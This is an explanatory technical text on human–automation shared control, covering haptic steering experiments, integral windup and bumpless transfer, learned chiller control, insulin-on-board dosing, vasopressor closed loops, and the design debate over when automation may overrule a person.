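Here θ is the actual angle of the wheel, θ_AI is the AI's target and k_AI is the stiffness, which determines how much torque a driver needs to hold the wheel away from that target. A driver holding the wheel 20° from the target has to apply 2 N·m if the stiffness is 0.1 N·m per degree, and 10 N·m if it is 0.5 N·m per degree. A low stiffness makes the AI easy to override but gives little help to a driver who has missed something, while a high stiffness can make overriding the AI exhausting when it is wrong.

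The driver's arms also act roughly like a spring, whose stiffness k_human rises when the driver grips harder and tenses opposing muscles. If tyre forces are small, the wheel settles where the two torques balance:

θ = (k_human · θ_human + k_AI · θ_AI) / (k_human + k_AI)

This is the blending formula again, with α = k_AI / (k_human + k_AI). The driver changes α by tensing or relaxing their arms, so no program has to choose it. If the motor's stiffness is 0.1, α is 0.67 when the driver's arms are relaxed (stiffness 0.05) and 0.2 when they are braced (stiffness 0.4).

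Haptic control can therefore still steer a car into the obstacle if the driver and the motor pull equally hard in opposite directions. But here the driver feels the motor's pull, and may have time to brace or give in.

Many controllers add an integral term, as in the PID formula, which makes the motor push harder the longer a disagreement lasts. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues used one in a driving simulator (*Who's the Boss?*, 2020). With their settings for haptic control, a driver who held the wheel at a constant distance from the motor's target would face twice the initial torque after half a second. Their automation replanned every 0.3 seconds from the current steering angle, which could reduce the disagreement before the torque built up. Without replanning or a similar adjustment, a driver who keeps overriding the automation meets increasing resistance.

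### Two driving experiments

Bhardwaj and colleagues had 11 drivers try three ways of dividing the steering:

- **Button takeover:** the automation steered until the driver pressed a button on the wheel, and a second press gave control back.
- **Automation-initiated takeover:** the driver steered, and the automation took over when it predicted a collision with an obstacle that it had detected.
- **Haptic shared control:** both applied torque throughout, with the motor soft enough for the driver to overpower.

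The simulated vehicle travelled at a constant 10 m/s along a winding track with ten obstacles on its centreline. Each obstacle appeared when the vehicle was 40 m away, which left about four seconds to react. In every run the experimenters hid two obstacles from the driver and another two from the automation. The drivers knew this would happen but not which obstacles would be hidden. Each driver completed three runs with each arrangement, for a total of 330 obstacles per arrangement.

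| Obstacles hit | Detectable by both | Hidden from driver | Hidden from automation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button takeover | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 10 of 330 |
| Automation-initiated takeover | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 22 of 330 |
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 6 of 330 |

A driver or an automation system working alone hit every obstacle hidden from it, and all three arrangements prevented most of those collisions. But drivers and automation working together hit nine detectable obstacles, a type of collision that never happened when either worked alone. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare the second controller to a back-seat driver who causes errors by distracting the first.

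The clearest result is the 19 collisions under automation-initiated takeover, in which the motor turned the wheel to avoid an obstacle that the driver couldn't see. Drivers often refused to let go and overpowered the motor, even though the experimenters had made it stiffer for this arrangement so that it could take the wheel. In a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, the automation could have steered regardless of the driver's grip.

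Haptic control had the fewest collisions, but there is only weak evidence that it prevents more collisions than a button. The choice of arrangement made a statistically significant difference only when the obstacle was hidden from the driver, and in that case automation-initiated takeover led to more collisions than either haptic control or the button. With haptic control, drivers strayed less from the centreline as they passed an obstacle than with either alternative, and they began to move aside earlier than with the button.

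The automation missed one obstacle in five, and the drivers expected it to miss some. Someone who has driven for months without a failure might react much more slowly. Bhardwaj and colleagues also suspect that they made the motor too stiff for haptic control, which would have made it harder for drivers to correct the automation when it missed an obstacle.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested failures that came without warning. Twenty-four drivers wearing virtual-reality headsets overtook a series of slower vehicles on a two-lane country road with oncoming traffic. The car held 50 km/h by itself, and the drivers could only steer. Each driver completed one fully manual drive, then eight automated drives, four with haptic shared control and four with traded control. At some point in every automated drive, the automation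 followed a path that would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened.

Under traded control, a driver torque above 0.2 N·m completely overrode the automation. Once the torque had stayed below 0.2 N·m for more than a second, the motor gradually took over again. Some drivers complained that they had to readapt after abrupt changes of control.

With haptic control, drivers responded sooner to the failure, kept a longer time margin to the motorcyclist and applied less peak force. The difference in response time is hard to interpret because George and colleagues detected the response from opposing torques in one mode and from the automation's loss of authority in the other. Conflict between the driver's torque and the motor's did not differ detectably between the two modes.

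After each drive, participants rated statements such as "the automated vehicle understood my intentions" from 1 to 10. The more the torques had opposed each other, the lower they rated this statement, with a slope of −0.34 (p = 0.001). This was the only one of 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings to be confirmed, but it remains significant after a standard correction for 15 tests. It is still only a correlation, since a badly timed manoeuvre could have caused both the opposing torque and the low rating.

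The automation in this experiment followed a recorded path and did not infer what the driver wanted. Drivers felt understood when the motor didn't resist them, so a designer could raise that rating by making the motor weaker. The feeling of control was an equally poor guide, since drivers who reacted later to the failure reported more control. George and colleagues treat their findings as preliminary, partly because all the drivers were aged 23 to 36 and came from one university community.

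### Measuring conflict between inputs

An AI that adjusts its behaviour to disagreement needs to measure that disagreement. George and colleagues multiplied the driver's torque by the motor's whenever both were above 0.2 N·m and pointed in opposite directions, dropped the minus sign, and averaged the result over the drive. The measure is large when the driver and motor push hard against each other.

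Varga and colleagues separate the direction of the disagreement from the difference in effort:

direction = ½ · (1 − cos φ)

effort = | |u_human| − |u_AI| | / ( |u_human| + |u_AI| )

Here φ is the angle between the two inputs, and the vertical bars around an input stand for its size. Both measures run from 0 to 1. On a steering wheel the inputs can only agree or oppose, so the direction measure is either 0 or 1. On a joystick that moves in two dimensions, inputs at right angles score 0.5. A few cases show how the measures differ:

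| Driver's torque (N·m) | Motor's torque (N·m) | Product of opposed torques | Direction | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +3 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| +2 | −2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| +3 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the direction measure shows complete opposition between two light touches, although the product is close to zero. Varga and colleagues therefore scale the direction measure down when both inputs are very small, so that sensor noise isn't counted as opposition.

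An average over a whole drive can hide a brief struggle that the driver remembers well. George and colleagues suggest measuring conflict around particular events, such as the moment the car begins to pull back into its lane.

None of these measures shows which side is right. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment, drivers resisted a motor that was steering them around an obstacle they couldn't see, and an automation that yielded to conflict would have hit it. Low conflict can be just as misleading. A driver who hasn't noticed the motorcyclist applies no opposing torque, so the measure stays at zero until the collision. Conflict is a good reason for an AI to check its estimate of the person's goal, but training a controller only to minimise conflict will produce one that yields to people or one that people have stopped resisting.

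### Choosing when to switch

Blending only works if a person steers continuously. An operator who only supervises a plant or a drone makes no continuous input to blend, so the AI and the operator have to take turns. Designers must then decide when the benefits of switching control outweigh the drawbacks.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, treat this as a game in which the person and the AI both try to minimise a shared cost. This cost includes task errors, the effort of whoever is in control and a penalty for each attempt to switch control. The rules favour the person, since the AI can take control from the person only if both agree, but the person can try to override the AI without its agreement, succeeding with probability *p*.

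Let V_AI be the expected future cost if the AI keeps control and V_human the cost if the person has it. Switching costs the person *h*, for instance in attention, and costs the AI *a*. When the AI is in control, there are three sensible choices:

| Choice | Expected future cost |
|---|---|
| The AI keeps control | V_AI |
| The person tries to override | p · V_human + (1 − p) · V_AI + h |
| Both agree that the person takes over | V_human + h + a |

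Write D for V_AI − V_human, the expected saving from having the person in control. Comparing the first two rows shows that an override attempt is worthwhile when D is at least h/p. Comparing the last two shows that agreement becomes cheaper than an override when D exceeds a/(1 − p). An override can therefore be the best choice only if h/p is no larger than a/(1 − p), which rearranges to

p ≥ h / (h + a)

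With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the threshold is 0.6. If p is 0.7, the AI should keep control while D is below 0.43, the person should override when D is between 0.43 and 0.67, and both should agree to switch when D is above 0.67. If p is only 0.5, an override is never the best choice, and the person should take over by agreement once D exceeds h + a = 0.5. This last boundary is different in the published theorem because its proof compares agreement with an override but not with leaving the AI in control.

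Two papers use the same equations but define *p* differently. *Flip-Team* defines it as the chance that an attempted override works, which might be low because the interface is slow. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, define it as the person's tendency to use their authority, which might be low because they are tired or trust the AI. The remedy for a slow interface is a better override button, whereas a tired operator needs an alert or a colleague.

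So far the evidence comes from simulations in which the person is also simulated. *Principled Authority Switching* tests the method on a drone that has to descend to a target altitude while *p* rises from 0.3 to 0.7 in the middle of the task and then falls to 0.4. The switching policy had an average total cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the person always had control and 45.6 when the AI did. A simple rule that called in the person whenever the error passed a fixed limit averaged 55.3, which was worse than leaving either one in control throughout.

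In a lane-keeping simulation, Banik and Hovakimyan reduced the worst-case cost by 18.65% compared with leaving the AI in control throughout. Permanent human control reduced it by 17.64%, so most of the gain came from involving the person at all. The modelled person steered by a fixed formula and never got tired.

The method needs a value for *p*, which has to be estimated for real operators. Banik and Hovakimyan propose dividing the number of overrides by the number of times the AI had control and had not requested a handover. If the estimate is too low, the system should alert the operator, and if it stays high, the operator may be intervening too often. But a low estimate is as ambiguous as the drop in interventions at Yokogawa's gas plant.

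The assumption of a shared goal is a more basic problem. In *Flip Co-op*, which presents an earlier version of the model, Banik and Hovakimyan (2025) suggest that uncertainty about overrides may come from a mismatch between the two parties' goals. If the goals matched perfectly, they argue, *p* would be 1. On that view, a model that has identical goals but an uncertain override leaves out the reason for the uncertainty.

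*Flip Co-op* includes a variant in which the person and the AI have partly different goals and separate costs. Overrides always succeed, and a single function tracks how either party's costs change when that party changes its action. This makes the switching problem easier to solve, but someone still has to write down the operator's costs in advance. Any cost left out, such as damp air in a laboratory, has no effect on the result.

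## What the controller must track when a person steps in

When a person overrides a controller, the equipment receives the person's command instead of the controller's, and later measurements reflect that command. A controller that still calculates as if its own command took effect will misinterpret those measurements. A feedback loop may accumulate a large correction and apply it when automatic control returns, and a drug controller may give a dose on top of one that a nurse has just injected.

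### Integral windup

Take the PID loop that runs the chiller's compressor, with an output from 0 (off) to 10 (full power). The loop is calling for 3 when a technician switches the compressor to manual and holds it at 3 to listen for a worn bearing. The building warms up, and for the next 30 minutes the water is 2 °C above its setpoint. The compressor stays at 3, but the program goes on calculating. If the integral gain Ki is 0.1 per °C per minute, the integral term grows by

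Ki · e · t = 0.1 × 2 × 30 = 6 units

Leaving aside the proportional term, the program now computes an output of 9. This build-up of 6 units, called integral windup, has no effect until the technician switches back to automatic, when the compressor jumps from 3 to 9. Some increase is right because the water is too warm, but the integral term shrinks only while the water is below its setpoint. At 1 °C below, each surplus unit takes ten minutes to disappear.

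Windup can also happen without a person, when equipment reaches its limit. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) simulate a car on cruise control that reaches a hill too steep for its engine. The throttle opens fully, the car slows down and the integral term grows. After 20 seconds the car is back at its set speed, but the controller's output is still above full throttle. The car overshoots and takes another 15 seconds to settle.

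In buildings the overshoot can last for hours. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of a heating system that shut down from 22:00 to 06:00 while its control loop kept running. The integral term grew during the shutdown, then held the valve fully open after the restart, and the room overshot its 21 °C setpoint by more than 6 °C. With the loop disabled overnight, the overshoot was below 0.5 °C.

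When a plant is off, the simplest remedy is to disable the loop. Under manual control, however, the plant is still running, and the controller must be ready to take over from whatever value the operator has chosen.

### Back-calculation and bumpless transfer

A common remedy, back-calculation, feeds the gap between the applied and the commanded output into the integral term:

dI/dt = Ki · e + (u_applied − u_commanded) / T_t

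The tracking time T_t sets how quickly the correction works. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) credits the method to Fertik and Ross, who published it in 1967. When the equipment applies the controller's command, the gap is zero and the formula is the ordinary integral. When a person holds the output below the controller's command, the gap is negative and reduces the integral term.

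In the compressor example, the error pushes the integral term up while the gap pulls it down. The two balance when

u_commanded − u_applied = T_t · Ki · e

With a T_t of 5 minutes, the difference is 5 × 0.1 × 2 = 1 unit, so the program's output is 4 instead of 9 when the technician switches back. With a T_t of 1 minute, it would be 3.2. Åström and Murray point out that the match is exact only when Ki · e is zero. They also warn against resetting the integral too quickly, because measurement noise can then trigger an unwanted reset.

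Bumpless transfer is a return to automatic control without a jump. Sala's university lecture slides, *Controladores PID con “tracking mode”* (2023), treat it as the same problem as windup, since in both cases an integrator keeps running while disconnected from the process. Industrial controllers often have the remedy built in. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a loop whose output starts from the operator's value when it returns to automatic. For loops with no integral term, the program adjusts a constant offset to get the same result.

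The controller can instead calculate only the change in output at each step and add it to the actuator's present position. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that this simplifies bumpless transfer, because the actuator's position replaces the stored integral. The next automatic adjustment starts from wherever the technician set the compressor.

Bumpless transfer removes the jump, but the starting value may still be wrong. If the compressor restarts at 3 with the water 2 °C too warm, the integral term adds only 0.2 units a minute and takes 15 minutes to add 3 units. The technician may prefer to raise the output by hand before switching back.

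All these methods require the applied value, which many controllers estimate instead of measuring. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, puts a copy of the actuator's limits inside the controller, which saves a measurement channel. The sample program in *Feedback Systems* does the same. This works for a valve that can't open beyond 100%, because the limit never changes, but not when a technician holds the valve at 30%, because the copy includes only the actuator's limits. On a shared variable, the controller has to read back the applied value or receive the person's command directly.

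### What a learned controller takes for its own work

When the operator set the chilled water to 6 °C at 14:05, the compressor's own loop worked normally because it followed whichever setpoint applied. The problem was in the AI one level up, which had asked for 9 °C. Åström and Murray describe a similar fault in controllers that estimate a process's state with a mathematical model. If the model receives the commanded input while the process receives a different one, the estimates go wrong. The error is then no longer confined to a single integral term, so back-calculation has to correct the whole model.

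A learned controller also has a model, but builds it from past data, so the error can outlast the override. Suppose the log records the AI's 9 °C setpoint for an afternoon when the chiller was making 6 °C water. A network trained on that log would associate 9 °C with the electricity used to make 6 °C water, and so underestimate how much warmer water saves.

The BCOOLER trials that DeepMind, Google and Trane published in 2022 show how many places there are for such a gap to open. One site was a university chiller plant that cooled several buildings. The other was a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, according to *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, BCOOLER went through these steps:

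1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as chiller temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers in use.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 limits, such as the highest permitted water temperature.
3. The program discarded combinations that seemed likely to break a limit.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases it tried a promising but less certain one.
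5. The building management system ran its own safety checks and could alter the chosen action before passing it to the equipment.

The team retrained the networks every day on the recorded conditions, actions and results. Because of step 5, the action BCOOLER chose was not always the one that produced the result. The software that turned its choices into equipment commands also changed several times during the trials. A log for this kind of controller must therefore record both the requested and the applied value, with the time and source of any change. How to count an altered action in the controller's score is a separate training question.

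A learned controller can adapt to a steady mismatch. At times BCOOLER aimed to keep the water in the shared supply pipe as warm as its limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C) allowed. The sensor inside the chiller read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe, so a chiller set to 45 °F delivered water at 43 °F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the pipe to 45 °F. This correction is right only as long as the mismatch lasts. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, a setting of 47 °F would deliver water at 47 °F and exceed the limit until the networks had relearned the relationship. A person's overrides are harder to adapt to because they come and go for reasons that the sensors may not record.

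A long override, such as a forgotten one that holds a chiller at 6 °C for a month, also gives the controller little to learn from, because the setting doesn't vary. The trial team had a similar problem with data from the existing rule-based controller, which had rarely varied the settings. They had about ten times as much of this data as they had from BCOOLER, but networks trained on it often predicted energy use from the conditions alone, so the team switched to training on BCOOLER's own data.

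### Crediting results to the right controller

To measure BCOOLER's energy savings, the team alternated it daily with the rule-based controller for three months at each site. It discarded the first two hours of data after every change so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's result. It then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and averaged the differences, weighting each by how common those conditions were. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

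Engineers had improved the rule-based controller while preparing the sites, which made it a strong baseline. However, BCOOLER saved most in cool weather at low load, and the trials took place between seasons, so the savings might be smaller over a year that included a hot summer. The team could not test which parts of the design produced the savings.

An operator's override needs the same care as a change of controller, but it is unscheduled. If the operator releases the 6 °C command at 08:30, the same two-hour rule would mean that the AI's performance couldn't be measured fairly until 10:30. Two hours suited these plants, but a building with thick concrete floors might need longer. Deleting every overridden hour from an evaluation would also be misleading. Operators tend to step in when something has gone wrong, so the remaining hours would make the AI look better than it is. It is better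 to report the overridden hours separately, with the reasons for them.

### Insulin on board

An operator can reverse a setpoint change but can't remove a drug once it has been injected. Insulin keeps lowering glucose for hours, so the controller must track the insulin already in the body as well as the pump's current flow.

Insulin on board is an estimate of how much insulin from earlier doses is still active. In the simplest version, the estimate falls in a straight line. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* gives the example of a 10-unit bolus (a dose given all at once) with the action time set to four hours. After two hours, the pump counts 5 units as still active.

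The pump then subtracts this amount when it works out a correction, the dose that brings high glucose down to its target:

correction = (glucose − target) / sensitivity − insulin on board

Sensitivity is the fall in glucose that one unit produces. For a person with a glucose level of 12 mmol/L, a target of 6, a sensitivity of 2 mmol/L per unit and 2 units still active,

correction = (12 − 6) / 2 − 2 = 1 unit

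Without subtracting the 2 units already active, the calculated dose would be 3 units. Together, the 5 units would lower glucose by 10 mmol/L, to a dangerous 2 mmol/L. Clinicians call this insulin stacking.

Calculators differ in how they subtract insulin on board. The formula in *AIDCare*, a prototype for managing diabetes, adds the insulin for a meal to the correction, subtracts insulin on board from the total, and keeps the result between zero and a maximum dose. The tubeless pump subtracts insulin on board from the correction. Suppose a person with a glucose level of 8 mmol/L has 2 units of insulin on board and needs 4 units for a meal and 1 unit for the correction before subtraction. The first method gives 4 + 1 − 2 = 3 units. The second gives 4 units if a negative correction counts as zero. A person who changes devices may therefore get a different dose from the same numbers.

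The straight line is also only an approximation. *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control* uses a model in which insulin passes through two compartments in turn, each emptying at a rate *k*. For a single dose *D*, solving its equations gives

insulin on board = D · (1 + k·t) · e^(−k·t)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms. With a *k* of 0.015 per minute, 4.6 of 10 units remain after two hours, close to the straight line's 5. After four hours 1.3 units remain, but the straight line has reached zero. If the action time is set shorter than the real one, the pump counts active insulin as gone and gives too much. It gives too little if the action time is set too long.

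The estimate of active insulin must also carry over when the mode changes, because insulin stays active after the person switches automation off. The Omnipod 5 pump system's bolus calculator, described in *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator*, includes insulin on board in both automated and manual modes.

The figure on the screen may not be the one the controller uses. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement by European and international diabetes societies, describes this problem in CamAPS FX. The system's "Active Insulin" display counts only doses the user gives through the calculator, not insulin the algorithm delivers. The user can set the displayed action time from two to eight hours, but the algorithm uses its own value, which it adjusts as it learns. A user who sees zero active insulin may still have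 a good deal of it from the algorithm, and could take another dose too soon.

### Injections the pump cannot see

A pump can count only the insulin it knows about. If someone injects 2 units with a pen and doesn't record them, the pump still sees a glucose level of 12 and calculates a correction of 3 units. A blocked or leaking tube causes the reverse error, since the pump records insulin that never reached the body. The same numbers show both:

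| Situation | Active insulin in the record | Active insulin in the body | Correction given | Glucose heads for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record is correct | 2 units | 2 units | 1 unit | 6 mmol/L |
| Pen injection not recorded | 0 units | 2 units | 3 units | 2 mmol/L |
| Recorded dose leaked out | 2 units | 0 units | 1 unit | 10 mmol/L |

The table assumes that the correction itself reaches the body and that nothing else affects glucose. A real automated system would cut its insulin flow as the sensor showed glucose falling, but it could not remove the 5 units already given.

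The position statement advises CamAPS FX users against manual corrections in automatic mode, except after a blocked infusion set or a similar fault. This exception fits the last row of the table, where the user knows that insulin is missing but the algorithm has no record of the loss. For the middle row, the pump needs a way to record an outside injection without delivering the dose again. Alternatively, the user can leave automatic mode until the injected insulin has worn off.

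In the retrospective analysis *Bolusing frequency and amount impacts glucose control during hybrid closed‐loop*, users with well-controlled diabetes gave themselves boluses through the pump more often than users with poorer control. More bolusing went with more time in the target glucose range, and the analysis found no link with time below it. These are correlations, and people who bolus often may also be careful in other ways. Still, the results give no sign that manual doses disrupt the controller when the pump records them.

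### False carbohydrates

Users can also give the controller false information on purpose. Automated insulin systems limit how much they will deliver, so a user who needs more may enter carbohydrates they don't intend to eat, and the pump then calculates a larger meal dose. Users exaggerate in the same way when they ask for 3 °C to get 6 °C from a system that averages their request with its own.

In *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, an interview study, a 46-year-old woman who used an open-source system described adding "a few more fake carbs" when changing her settings had not helped. The system then "reacts a little more aggressively", she said. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* suggests that users may trick these systems more often than clinicians realise, because many hesitate to mention it.

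Some clinicians recommend entering false carbohydrate amounts. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, an Italian position statement, discusses an algorithm called SmartGuard, which reduces a meal dose when it predicts low glucose. Users can't turn this feature off, and it often leaves glucose too high after meals. The statement says users can work around it by entering 10% to 70% more carbohydrate than they plan to eat. For another system, Control-IQ, it advises against relying on false carbohydrates, especially in sleep mode, and recommends manual correction doses at least two to three hours apart. Because the workaround depends on the details of one product, a user who carries the habit to another may get a different response.

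Suppose a person who takes one unit of insulin for every 10 g of carbohydrate eats 40 g but enters 60 g. The pump gives 6 units instead of 4 and correctly counts all 6 as active, but the meal record is 20 g too high. If the person needed 6 units for the 40 g, their true ratio was one unit for every 6.7 g, but the record makes the 10 g setting look right. The system may also deliver more insulin to cover the 20 g that the person never ate.

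The limits that users work around exist for safety, but *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* explains that such limits can leave a system unable to cope with illness, high-fat meals or hormonal changes. Users then give manual corrections and risk overcorrecting. CamAPS FX lets users ask for more or less insulin more directly. Its "Boost" mode makes the algorithm up to about 35% more responsive to high glucose without changing the target, while "Ease-off" reduces delivery and raises the target. Users can choose either mode without falsifying the controller's record of what they ate.

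### Manual doses beside blood-pressure control

Hospitals have tested similar controllers for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A sensor measures the pressure, a program calculates a dose and a pump delivers it, while an anaesthetist or nurse supervises and can give drugs by hand. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) reviews trials in which PID controllers adjusted the dose of the vasopressor norepinephrine. Patients had low blood pressure less than 2% of the time under closed-loop control and 12% to 26% of the time under manual control.

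The delay before a drug acts makes it easy for a person and a controller to treat the same problem twice. According to the review, a bolus of phenylephrine, another vasopressor, takes one to three minutes to raise the pressure, and a change in a norepinephrine infusion takes three to five. Suppose a patient's pressure is 10 mmHg below target and an anaesthetist injects phenylephrine by hand. For the next two minutes the controller still measures an error of 10 mmHg. With an integral gain of 0.1 µg/min per mmHg per minute, it adds

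0.1 × 10 × 2 = 2 µg/min

of norepinephrine, on top of any increase from the proportional term. Both drugs then take effect and the pressure may overshoot. The controller cuts the infusion in response, and when the phenylephrine wears off the pressure may fall again. Back-calculation would not help here, because the pump delivered exactly what the controller commanded. The missing information is the other drug.

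The anaesthetist could record the bolus with one button, and the controller could then hold its infusion steady until the drug has had time to act. Felippe and colleagues recommend a minimum time between dose changes and a cap on how fast the dose can rise, which would also limit the damage from an unrecorded bolus. Both safeguards would slow the controller's response when the patient's pressure really is falling.

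A controller might instead try to detect the bolus from an unexpected rise in pressure, but noisy readings make this risky. The review describes ADIVA, a system for patients giving birth, which adjusted the speed of each bolus according to whether the pressure was rising or falling. Its median error was 13.1%, compared with 9.5% for the version without that feature. Felippe and colleagues suggest that the added logic caused overshoot by reacting to unreliable finger-cuff readings.

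The controller must also check that its own doses were delivered. Two studies in the review documented communication failures between the controller and the pump, which can delay or lose a dose change. The controller should count only the doses the pump confirms, because otherwise it could count drugs that are still in the syringe. It also needs a limit on how long it uses an old pressure reading when the signal drops out, because the integral term can wind up on an error that may no longer exist.

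No one knows how often clinicians' manual doses disrupt these controllers. Felippe and colleagues found that studies often describe overrides only in words, without numbers, and they ask researchers to report how many overrides occurred and why.

Other actions by the staff can matter as much as the drugs they give. Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, tested a controller on two anaesthetised pigs while surgeons in training operated on them. In the first pig, the controller raised the pressure with norepinephrine but kept it within 5 mmHg of the target only 57% of the time and never settled there. Over four hours, the surgeons had removed the animal's spleen, both kidneys and part of its liver. Sriram and colleagues suggest that these extreme conditions may explain the result, and note that blood loss calls for a transfusion. The controller's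 integral term raises the dose when an error persists, whether or not the cause is blood loss. A cap on the infusion rate limited the dose, but the researchers raised the cap after any trial in which the controller reached it. Each drug was tested on only one pig, and each trial took place at a different stage of surgery, so the results show only that the system can work.

The researchers stopped the norepinephrine for ten minutes between trials. Its half-life is about 2.4 minutes, so roughly 6% of the last dose remained when the next trial began. The pause served the same purpose as the two discarded hours in the cooling trials.

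Intravenous fluid stays in the body longer and is harder to remove. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* (Avital, Snider and colleagues, 2022) identifies ten systems that adjust fluids to a patient's response. None sets its own target. Some only recommend a volume, and a clinician sets the pump, so the delivered volume can differ from the recommended one at every step.

Tracking the total volume delivered matters most for controllers that adapt to the patient. Suppose a controller gives 250 ml of fluid while a nurse gives another 250 ml by hand, which the controller doesn't record, and the patient's blood pressure rises by 10 mmHg. The controller would calculate a rise of 10 mmHg per 250 ml, when the true figure was 5 mmHg. The next time the patient needed fluid, it would give half as much as it should.

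## When the machine may overrule the person

A nurse's injection or an operator's setpoint can be a mistake, and some machines have the authority to block or reverse it. BACnet's ranking allows this by placing automatic life-safety commands above the manual operator's. Engineers disagree about how far such authority should go.

### Two views of final authority

Final authority is the power to settle a conflict between two commands. Human-centred automation, a school of design that developed mainly in aviation, always gives it to the person. Its defenders argue that people who answer for the result must be able to control it, and that designers can't foresee every situation, so someone must be able to handle the rest. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic follows the same principle by requiring drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances".

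Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that the machine should sometimes be allowed to overrule the person. People get distracted, misread situations and take time to react. A computer that detects the car in front braking hard can apply the brakes while the driver is still looking at a phone. They also use responsibility, otherwise an argument for human authority, to support their view. If an accident unfolds faster than anyone could respond, they say, it may be unwise to blame the driver just because the driver held all the authority.

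### Hard limits, soft limits and separate shutdowns

A hard limit blocks a command however much the person insists. A soft limit resists the command but gives way if the person persists.

In modern Airbus airliners, computers interpret the pilot's stick movements. In normal operation, they prevent the plane from banking beyond 67° or pulling more than 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity), however far the pilot moves the stick. In Boeing's 777, the control wheel pushes back towards a shallower angle past 35° of bank, but a pilot who pushes harder can keep rolling.

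Airbus's approach lets a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain pull the stick fully back and get the steepest climb the aircraft can safely make, without having to judge how close it is to stalling. The argument for Boeing's is that a pilot may have a good reason to exceed a limit, even if doing so damages the aircraft. Supporters of soft limits sometimes cite a Boeing 747 that dived from 41,000 ft to 9,500 ft near San Francisco in 1985. The crew pulled out at about 5 g, twice the Airbus limit, and landed safely. But nobody knows whether 2.5 g would have been enough, and a hard limit on bank might have prevented the dive.

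Automatic emergency braking is less controversial because it usually acts when the driver has given no command. Japan's Institute for Traffic Accident Research and Data Analysis examined 359 head-on and rear-end collisions from 1993 to 2001 and found that 37.9% of the drivers had neither braked nor steered. A typical system warns the driver first and brakes only if the driver does not respond in time. Some fighter aircraft have a similar system that pulls the aircraft up when the pilot ignores a ground-collision warning, then returns control once the path is clear.

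Process plants enforce their hard limits with a separate shutdown system that has its own sensors, logic and valves. If the pressure in a vessel passes a fixed limit, this system cuts off the feed, whatever the operator or the controller has commanded. Because the system is separate, a fault in the controller can't disable it. An authorised person can usually bypass it for maintenance, but only through a formal procedure. This arrangement works because most plants can be made safe by stopping everything. An aircraft in flight can't, so a system that overrules the pilot has to keep it flying.

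### Inagaki and Sheridan's calculation

Inagaki and Sheridan compare warnings with automatic action in two driving situations. In the first, the car in front brakes hard and the driver doesn't react. The chances of avoiding an accident are

with a warning: d · b · r

with automatic braking: d · b

Here *d* is the chance that the computer detects the hazard, *b* is the chance that it correctly registers that the driver isn't braking, and *r* is the chance that the driver responds to a warning in time. If *d* and *b* are both 0.99 and *r* is 0.7, a warning prevents 69% of accidents and automatic braking prevents 98%. Because *r* can't exceed 1, a warning can't prevent more accidents than automatic braking.

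In the second situation, the driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The computer can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel (soft protection) or briefly ignore the driver's steering (hard protection). Warnings and soft protection work only if the driver gives up the manoeuvre, so hard protection prevents the most accidents.

A false detection is equally likely to trigger any of these responses, but the consequences differ. An unnecessary warning is annoying, while unnecessary emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision. Hard protection can stop a driver from making a safe lane change, whereas soft protection lets the driver override it. The computer can reduce false detections by waiting for more evidence, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond.

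Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai had tested both situations in a driving simulator, using a computer that never made a mistake. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but had reservations about hard protection, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they failed to do but resent one that stops them from doing what they want. They propose letting the driver take back authority, as soft protection does.

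The formulas show that automatic action prevents more accidents once a hazard exists. To decide whether overruling people is worthwhile, a designer also needs to know how often hazards occur and how harmful each kind of mistake is, which the formulas don't include.

### When an alarm justifies overruling

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the commands people give is hazardous. A detector catches 99% of the hazardous commands but also raises an alarm for 1% of the safe ones. For 100,000 commands, that gives:

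| | Hazardous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Alarms | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |

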